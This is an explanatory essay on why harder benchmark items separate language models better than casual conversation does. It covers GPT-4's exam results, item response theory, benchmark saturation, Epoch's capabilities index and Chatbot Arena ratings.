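# How benchmarks reveal differences between language models that casual use hides

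## The claim that harder tasks separate language models

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Many people already knew its predecessor, GPT-3.5, from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation but appears once a task's complexity "reaches a sufficient threshold". Above that threshold, the company said, GPT-4 is more reliable, more creative and better at following nuanced instructions. Fortune (2023) quoted these lines the same day. As evidence for its claim, OpenAI published a long table of both models' scores on school, university and professional examinations.

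If the claim is right, someone who compares two models by chatting with them may think they are equal even when one is far better at drafting a contract or repairing a program. Telling them apart would require testing them on harder tasks and interpreting the scores carefully.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word in a document. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way on internet text and licensed data, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers steer the model towards what users want. The finished model can answer questions, write essays and produce computer code, but its makers have to test it to find out which abilities it gained from training.

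Testers usually compare language models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. MMLU, a prominent benchmark in 2023, has about 14,000 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage of items it answers correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. A professional examination can also serve as a benchmark, with the advantage that thousands of people have taken it.

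A score records performance, which is what a model did on a given test under given conditions. Capability is what the model can do with good prompting and suitable tools and time, and testers have to infer it from performance. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the difference with a system that solves mazes. Its performance is the share of mazes it solves, while its capability might be the largest maze it can reliably solve. Testing it on smaller mazes would raise the percentage without changing the capability. Burden also points out that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in capability, because a test on which both get nearly everything right has little room to separate them.

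Test performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. A model can also fail a test despite having the relevant competence. One that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format but still, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), show that competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

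The test setup can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out unaided. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the model scored at best 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games to two settings that stopped the model from losing its earlier reasoning and moves. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with the later model support the finding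 that such settings can raise scores substantially.

Either setup can be appropriate, depending on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize keeps the standard version because it puts every company's model behind the same interface. However, a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always grade answers by the same rule but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

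### What the examinations showed

OpenAI's exam results are performances in this sense. Seven of the 34 rows in its table appear below, with OpenAI's estimated percentile among human test takers for each score. Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. The LSAT and the GRE are admission tests for law school and graduate school. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, scored from 1 to 5, let American high school students earn university credit.

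| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (about 10th) | 298 (about 90th) | 298 (about 90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (about 40th) | 161 (about 83rd) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Quantitative (of 170) | 147 (about 25th) | 157 (about 62nd) | 163 (about 80th) |
| AP Calculus BC (of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| GRE Writing (of 6) | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
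| AP English Literature (of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AP Art History (of 5) | 5 (86th–100th) | 5 (86th–100th) | 5 (86th–100th) |

GPT-4's bar exam score became its best-known exam result, although other researchers have since disputed the reported percentile. Across all 34 exams, GPT-4 with image input beat GPT-3.5 on 26, tied on seven and lost on one. The loss was on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, where GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36.

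The ties have different causes. In AP Art History, both models earned the highest grade, so the grade could not have shown any difference between them. AP grades are also coarse. On AP Environmental Science, another tie at 5, GPT-4 earned the top grade with only about 70% of the multiple-choice questions right, so two models can perform quite differently and still get the same grade. In English Literature, both models scored below most students, so the exam was not too easy for them, but GPT-4 still showed no visible improvement. Difficulty alone therefore does not guarantee a gap, because the task must also require something that one model does better than the other.

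### How OpenAI simulated the exams

OpenAI used the most recent public past papers where it could and bought 2022–2023 practice material for the rest. It did not train the model specifically for the exams. For each multiple-choice question, the testers first showed the model several worked answers from a similar exam, then had it write an explanation, and used that to get its answer letter. For most exams, they settled on this method using one paper, then ran the model once on a second, held-back paper to get the reported score. The model got one attempt at each written question, and one or two paid graders with relevant marking experience scored the formal essays. A separate team from Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a centre at Stanford University, ran the bar exam test.

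Some of the test conditions favoured GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could not take in images, so the testers replaced diagrams in multiple-choice questions with a placeholder that had a meaningless file name. On AP Statistics, a common failed answer from a model without the images was that it could not decide without the graph. Gaps caused by missing images don't reflect the complexity of the task, and using GPT-4's text-only scores removes them. GPT-4's lead then shrinks from 16 points to 10 on GRE Quantitative, but stays at 85 points on the bar exam, which had no images. OpenAI also found afterwards that its code had extracted the final answer letter inconsistently between runs, but judged the effect to be minimal.

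Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can also inflate scores. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character snippets of each exam question. It found none of the bar exam questions, but it did find 39% of the LSAT questions and both GRE Writing prompts. For each exam, it compared the full score with an estimate based only on the clean questions, those it had not found, and reported the lower of the two. GPT-4's LSAT score was higher on the clean questions, 169 compared with 163, so familiarity does not explain its lead on that exam. OpenAI could not make this comparison for GRE Writing, which had no clean prompts.

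### Three claims in one sentence

OpenAI's remark about complexity combines several claims, and the exams support some of them better than others.

The part of the claim with the least evidence is that the two models differ little on easy tasks. OpenAI published no measurement of casual conversation, and when it had people compare the models' answers to real users' prompts, they preferred GPT-4's about 70% of the time, which suggests the difference was noticeable.

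OpenAI's claim that the difference appears once tasks become complex enough has to be tested on a series of similar tasks of rising difficulty, because unrelated exams such as calculus and art history differ in far more than difficulty. The table contains two such series, and they show opposite trends. On the theory exams for sommeliers, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 grows from 12 percentage points at the introductory level to 28 at the certified level and 31 at the advanced level, which fits OpenAI's claim. On Leetcode programming problems, the lead shrinks from 46 points on the easy ones (31 of 41 solved, against 12) to 16 on the medium ones (21 of 80, against 8) and 7 on the hard ones (3 of 45, against none). Greater difficulty therefore does not always widen the gap, since in 2023 both models failed nearly all the hard Leetcode problems, which left little room for a lead.

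The last claim, which is only implied, is that exams written for people are a good place to find tasks of the right difficulty. Right after its sentence about complexity, OpenAI turned to exams "to understand the difference between the two models". Examiners design exams to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, and readers who have never heard of MMLU can understand the results. But examiners base the difficulty on what people find hard, and the order of difficulty can differ for a model. The AMC 12 is for older pupils and covers more mathematics than the AMC 10, yet GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12 and 30 on the AMC 10. Each contest has only 25 questions, so luck may account for part of that gap. Luck is a less likely explanation for why GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the semifinal of the US biology olympiad but stayed below the 5th in competitive programming on the site Codeforces.

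The level of complexity that separates models also changes as models improve. As of 1 October 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which ranks models on a set of legal reasoning tasks, scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. A lawyer choosing among them would learn almost nothing from the ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's newest model that year, reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It described both benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. A level of complexity that separates one pair of models may therefore not separate another. The bar exam separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 by 85 points, but that is no reason to expect it to separate two models of late 2026.

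### Four meanings of "threshold"

OpenAI's word "threshold" has at least four uses in discussions of AI, and they are easy to run together.

- A complexity threshold is the level of task difficulty at which a difference between two models becomes visible. If a 20-point lead counts as visible, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 cross it on the wine papers between the introductory and the certified level.
- A pass mark is the score that an examining body has set as sufficient for a licence or certificate. Each US state that uses the Uniform Bar Exam chooses its own, and GPT-4's 298 was enough to pass.
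- An emergent ability is one that smaller models appear to lack and larger ones to have, with little in between. A candidate from the technical report is Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, on which accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.
- A decision threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. A company might promise, for instance, to add safeguards before it releases any model that could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

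Pass/fail results can be a poor measure of how much two models differ. Two models may score one point either side of a pass mark and be equally good for every practical purpose, while two others may both pass the bar exam with scores a hundred points apart.

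## Why the gap between two models depends on how hard the question is

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 grew as the sommelier exams got harder and shrank as the Leetcode programming problems got harder. One formula from item response theory can account for both trends. This statistical approach from educational testing puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on a single scale.

### Ability minus difficulty

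In the simplest version, which statisticians call the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that a test taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each test taker has a numerical ability and each item has a numerical difficulty. P depends only on the difference between the two. When they are equal, exp(0) is 1 and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker gets it right half the time. A test taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and one three units above gets it right 95% of the time.

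Testers estimate these difficulties from the right and wrong answers of many test takers, rather than by judgement. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit those answers. If the test takers are language models, an item that people find hard but most models get right will be rated easy. OpenAI took a similar approach with HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. According to its GPT-4 report, it set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well its smaller models had done on them.

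The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns out to be exactly the difference between the two numbers:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

When two models answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out if we subtract one model's log-odds of a correct answer from the other's. The better model's lead in log-odds is therefore the same on every question, but its lead in percentage points, which benchmarks nearly always report, depends on how hard the question is.

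### Where the gap is widest

The table shows how often model A, with an ability of 2, and model B, with an ability of 1, would answer correctly at seven levels of difficulty. The last column gives roughly how many questions each model would have to answer before we could distinguish the gap from luck.

| Difficulty | Model A | Model B | Gap (percentage points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
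| −3 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 730 |
| −1 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 112 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 | 52 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 | 112 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 | 730 |

Each model's ability is the same in every row. Someone who tried the two models only on items of difficulty −3 would see both get nearly everything right, while someone who used only items of difficulty 6 would see both get nearly everything wrong.

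The gap peaks at a difficulty of 1.5, midway between the two abilities, because of the shape of the curve. A small rise in difficulty lowers a model's chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, and very little when it is near 100% or 0%. As questions get harder, model B reaches the steep part of its curve first, so its chance of success falls faster than model A's and the gap widens. The gap stops widening when both chances are falling at the same rate, which happens when one is as far above 50% as the other is below. After that point, model A's chance falls faster and the gap narrows. The gap is at most about 24.5 points for a lead of one unit and about 46 points for a lead of two.

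The last column depends on a conventional test for luck. If each model answers its own random sample of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√((P_A(1 − P_A) + P_B(1 − P_B)) / n)

where P_A and P_B are the two models' chances of success. Statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously when it reaches 1.96 standard errors, and the table gives the n at which the expected gap is exactly that large. These numbers are on the low side, since a real test of that size would still miss the gap about half the time. A tester who wanted to catch it four times in five would need about twice as many questions. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number, because some of the luck then affects both alike.

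Testers call the two ends of the table the ceiling, where a test is too easy for the models compared, and the floor, where it is too hard. Scores bunch together at both ends. The floor can be above 0% and the ceiling below 100%. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions yields 25%, and a perfect model will score below 100% if the benchmark's answer key contains mistakes.

When both models score close to 100%, a small gap in percentage points can still matter. On the easiest items in the table, model B fails 2.7 times as often as model A. A person asking a dozen questions wouldn't notice the difference, but a company processing a million documents might.

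### Items that separate models sharply, and items that don't

The one-parameter formula treats all items as equally good at telling strong test takers from weak ones. A second version drops that assumption by adding a discrimination parameter, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. If a is 2, models A and B are 46 points apart on an item of difficulty 1.5, but only 0.03 points apart on one of difficulty −3. If a is 0.5, the gap is 12 points at 1.5 and 4 points at −3. An item with high discrimination therefore separates models well within a narrow band of ability but barely separates them outside it. If a is close to zero, the better model has almost no advantage at any difficulty.

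Low discrimination may be why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied on AP English Literature, though the coarse grades could also have hidden a modest improvement.

### GPT-4's results on the same scale

Converting OpenAI's sommelier and Leetcode scores into log-odds gives a rough test of the theory.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap (percentage points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory Sommelier | 92% | 80% | 12 | 1.06 |
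| Certified Sommelier | 86% | 58% | 28 | 1.49 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 77% | 46% | 31 | 1.37 |
| Leetcode, easy | 76% | 29% | 46 | 2.01 |
| Leetcode, medium | 26% | 10% | 16 | 1.16 |
| Leetcode, hard | 7% | 0% | 7 | undefined |

On the wine exams, the gap in percentage points more than doubles between the first level and the third, while the gap in log-odds changes much less and doesn't rise steadily. Given GPT-4's actual scores, a constant log-odds lead of 1.3 would have produced gaps of about 16, 23 and 29 points, so most of the growth needs no special explanation. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on the introductory paper, so GPT-4 could lead by at most 20 points there. Both models scored lower on the harder papers, which left room for a larger gap. The gap also came close to its limit on those papers, since a log-odds lead of 1.37 can't produce a gap of more than about 33 points at any difficulty.

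Success rates on the Leetcode problems fall from near the middle of the range to about zero as the problems get harder. A constant lead of 1.5 in log-odds would have given gaps of about 35, 19 and 5 points, and the actual gaps also shrink. The match is only rough, and the data are imprecise. The gap on the hard problems comes from three solutions, so it could be due to luck. The lead on those problems also can't be calculated in log-odds, because one model solved none of them and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

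Harder tasks show bigger gaps between two models only until the difficulty reaches the midpoint between the models' abilities. Beyond that, the gap shrinks. OpenAI's remark about complexity describes the range where the gap is still growing. In March 2023, a typical chat was probably in that range for these two models, while hard programming problems were already well past the midpoint.

Percentage-point gaps can also mislead when compared across benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, GPT-4 scored 95.3% and GPT-3.5 85.5%, a gap of about 10 points. On HumanEval they scored 67.0% and 48.1%, a gap of about 19 points. But GPT-4's lead in log-odds was larger on HellaSwag, at 1.24 compared with 0.78 on HumanEval. GPT-4 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-3.5 on HellaSwag and nearly two-thirds as many on HumanEval.

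These results don't prove the formula right, because they cover only three exam levels, and an exam score averages over items of many difficulties, so its log-odds only approximate what the formula describes. GPT-4's lead also varied between subjects, from 0.46 on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, to 2.16 on GSM-8K, which tests grade-school mathematics. Part of the GSM-8K lead may come from practice, since OpenAI included some of that benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data. But the spread is wide enough to suggest that a single number can't describe how much better GPT-4 was.

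### When a whole benchmark reaches its ceiling

As models improve, each benchmark moves from the middle of the table towards the top, and the end of that process is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper's term is "stagnated".

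Five models that all score about 30% have not mastered the task. They may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, and the benchmark will then separate models again. Faulty grading can also make scores plateau. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, many of the tasks that models often fail have automatic checks that reject working solutions. A benchmark can still separate models that score above human level, so reaching that level doesn't mean the benchmark is saturated.

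Akhtar and colleagues measured how tightly the top scores cluster on 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them drawn from AI developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the top five models are tied and drops towards 0 as they spread out. They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means the top five lie within about 0.6 standard errors of each other. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

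The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than it sounds because it depends on how the standard error was calculated. The paper uses the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 90%. The paper's method treats the benchmark as having 100 items, which gives a standard error of 4 points and an index of 0.78. With all 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. The order of the benchmarks is more reliable than the "nearly half" count. In the paper's own test using the full number of items, the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

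The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be too hard for current models or too noisy.

Older benchmarks appear more likely to be saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though a difference that small could be chance. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more items. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation.

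Saturation also depends on the test setup. OpenAI called ARC-AGI-3 saturated, but models still score well below the maximum in its standard setup.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark covers the range from the models of 2019 to those of 2026. FrontierMath would put all the early models at 0%, and the recent ones would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. Their equation is the two-parameter formula again, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

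score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a language model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used above, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The method works because the same models have taken several benchmarks. Suppose models X and Y have both taken an easy benchmark, and Y and Z have both taken a hard one. X and Z have no test in common, but Y's results show how much the two benchmarks differ in difficulty, and so how much X and Z differ in capability. Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. They left out any model with three or fewer scores because its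 links to the rest would be too weak.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 and measured everything else relative to those values. According to Epoch AI, the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a single value is meaningful only when compared with another.

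The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 on the index and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113, according to data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Their 90% intervals, 121 to 130 and 105 to 118 respectively, don't overlap, so GPT-4's lead is probably real. But the size of the lead depends on which versions are compared, since the June 2023 release of GPT-4 scored 122 and the November release of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 118.

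Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, now holds the record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had just switched to a Bayesian method of fitting the index, which produces a probability for each possible value of a model's capability. Barry (2026) notes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one benefit is direct comparison between models. Epoch now estimates a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

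Very low and very high scores also make the curve hard to fit. When every model does badly on a new benchmark, the scores all lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. At the other end, a score of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to 6.9, but 100% corresponds to infinity. Perfect scores may therefore have to be replaced with slightly lower ones, and the choice of replacement can affect the result, as Tim H notes in the title of a 2026 post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. To avoid the extremes, Epoch AI requires each model in its separate mathematics and software engineering indices to have at least two scores between 5% and 95%.

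### Is one number enough?

The method assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The companies seem to be training their models for somewhat different things.

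The top models on the index are also uneven across subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A programmer choosing by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering. Astra's overall score has since risen to 169, a bigger change than its original lead, and Epoch warns that old models' scores can change whenever it adds new data.

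A single number describes models even less well outside the abilities that most benchmarks measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to fit item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three dimensions to explain most of the differences between the models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

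A model can also rank high on the index without being good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index seems most useful for tracking broad progress over years, when a difference of 40 points is much larger than the unevenness between subjects. Scores on the relevant kind of task are a better guide for choosing between two current models a few points apart.

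### Tests that adjust to the model

Items at the ceiling and the floor reveal so little that a tester can save effort by skipping them. An adaptive test does this by starting with an item of medium difficulty, then giving a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake. The computer updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and soon settles on items that the model gets right about half the time.

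Items that a language model passes about half the time are the most useful for measuring its ability. In the one-parameter item response model, an item's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing it. This is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. Estimating a model's ability with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 44 such items, compared with about 123 items that it passes 90% of the time, or nearly 1,700 that it passes 99.3% of the time.

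Big benchmarks are expensive to run, so adaptive testing could save a lot of money. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, added it to HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating language models. They estimate the difficulty of every question from the answers of models already tested, then use those difficulties to choose questions for each new model. When all the models answer the same questions, the method doesn't change the ranking. On one dataset of online comments, ability estimates and plain average scores put the models in the same order. The method helps when models answer different questions, because a plain average would penalise whichever model got the harder ones. In the safety study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could replace several of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual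 cost.

Adaptive testing assumes that question difficulties estimated from older models also hold for new ones, which may not be true if a new model has an unusual mix of strengths. It also can't make a benchmark harder than its hardest questions. A saturated benchmark such as FrontierMath's top tier can have very few questions left that the best models would pass half the time, so someone has to write new ones.

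## What everyday conversation can and cannot show

Someone who spends an afternoon trying out a new chatbot is testing it with whatever questions they happen to ask and scoring it by their overall impression. Designers of adaptive tests look for questions that a model gets right about half the time, but people who chat with a model choose questions because they want answers. What they learn about the model depends on how hard those questions are for it and how well they can judge the replies.

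### What people ask chatbots

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model sort them by topic so that no person read them. Nearly 80% fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only 4.2% were about computer programming. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework their own text. In about 11% of messages, users expressed a view or a feeling without asking for anything, so there was no right answer for a better model to give. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

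Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, and their sample covers personal accounts only, so it leaves out businesses and software developers. Other groups use language models differently. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Topic is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a request for practical guidance may concern a pasta sauce or an interaction between two medicines.

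Still, it seems likely that most of these requests are easy for a current model, and a rough calculation shows what follows. Take models A and B from the earlier table, whose abilities are one unit apart. Suppose that 90% of a user's prompts are very easy (difficulty −3), where the models' success rates differ by 1.13 percentage points, and 10% are middling (difficulty 1.5), where they differ by 24.5. The overall gap is

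0.9 × 1.13 + 0.1 × 24.5 ≈ 3.5 points

Model A succeeds on 95.6% of the prompts and model B on 92.2%. About 70% of the gap comes from the 10% of prompts that are not easy. The user would have to send each model about 365 prompts to distinguish the gap from luck, compared with 30 if all the prompts were of medium difficulty. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. At that rate, the comparison would take 14 weeks with each model, even if every message were a new question and the user graded every answer correctly.

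The 90–10 split is an assumption, because Chatterji and colleagues did not measure difficulty. A programmer whose prompts were half easy and half middling would see a gap of about 13 points and need only 87 prompts per model to detect it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a new model is better even though both report their experience accurately.

### Turning votes into ratings

The largest public record of people comparing chatbots comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 and later took the names LMArena and Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns the votes into ratings. It uses the same logistic formula as item response theory, with the opponent's ability in place of the question's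 difficulty. By a convention borrowed from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a model that leads by d points should win a share

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes that name a winner. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of them.

Chiang and colleagues also checked whether the visitors' prompts were hard enough to separate models. They compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 87% on a difficult kind of C and C++ programming, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, and it may have favoured GPT-4 because the two models are closely related. With only 30 prompts per topic, the true figure for films could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%, but the spread from 53% to 97% is too wide to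 be due to chance.

GPT-4 won 65% of the comparisons on basic Python and 97% of those on Python games. This is the most useful contrast because both topics involve the same programming language and differ mainly in how much the model has to get right. Comparing film recommendations with game programming is less useful because they differ in many ways besides difficulty.

OpenAI had human labellers compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 prompts that people had sent through ChatGPT or the company's interface for developers. The labellers saw one answer from each model, in random order and without the models' names, and preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. That rate corresponds to a lead of about 149 points on the Arena scale.

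OpenAI removed very common prompts and short ones such as "Hello, ChatGPT!" before the comparison, and the two models were probably most alike on those. The labellers also saw both answers side by side, which people rarely do when they chat. An ordinary user in March 2023 would therefore probably have noticed a smaller difference than 70.2% suggests, though nobody knows how much smaller.

In November 2025, LMArena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking of models on its hardest prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these prompts stand out for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. They make up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the older "Hard" category. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert ratings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025, and singles out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok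 4.1.

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Lead | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1460 | 1465 | Grok by 5 | 51% |
| Expert | 1545 | 1440 | Opus by 105 | 65% |

Visitors would have found the two models equally good on ordinary prompts but preferred Opus about two times in three on expert prompts. The general ranking can hide a lead like that because expert prompts are rare. Winning 65% instead of 50% on 5.5% of the prompts adds less than one percentage point to a model's overall win rate.

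This pair is an extreme case. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts, more than any other model, and Grok 4.1 lost 25, but most models moved far less. Models that write out their reasoning before answering typically gained 15 points, and the others typically lost 9. The expert ranking also has different judges, because whoever writes a prompt also judges the answers. A specialist may catch mistakes that a layperson would miss, so some of the 105 points may reflect better judging rather than harder questions.

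### What voters notice and what they miss

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed more than 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters valued accuracy above any other quality. But accuracy often did little to help them choose between answers. An AI judge gave 40% of the answers a perfect score for accuracy, and voters declared a tie or rejected both answers in nearly a third of the comparisons.

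Fradkin and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, while differences among answers from the same model accounted for the other 91%. A user can therefore learn very little about a model from one brilliant or foolish reply, though that may be the reply they remember.

People also can't reward accuracy that they don't check. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 Arena comparisons involving GPT-4-Turbo, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time, and with each other 90% of the time when the opponent was Llama-2-13b and 79% when it was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the votes are of decent quality. They think the students agreed less with the voters than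 with each other mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The overlooked errors made the models look closer in quality than they were. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 76% according to the original voters, but 83% and 89% according to the two students. Its win rate against Llama-2-13b was 81% according to the voters, and 89% and 87% according to the students. The prompts and answers were the same, so the wider gap came from more careful judging.

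Voters' mistakes do even more harm when the prompts are easy. If voters always chose the correct answer when only one was correct, and chose at random otherwise, model A would win 51.7% of the votes on the 90–10 mix. If they spotted the correct answer only three times in four, it would win 50.9%.

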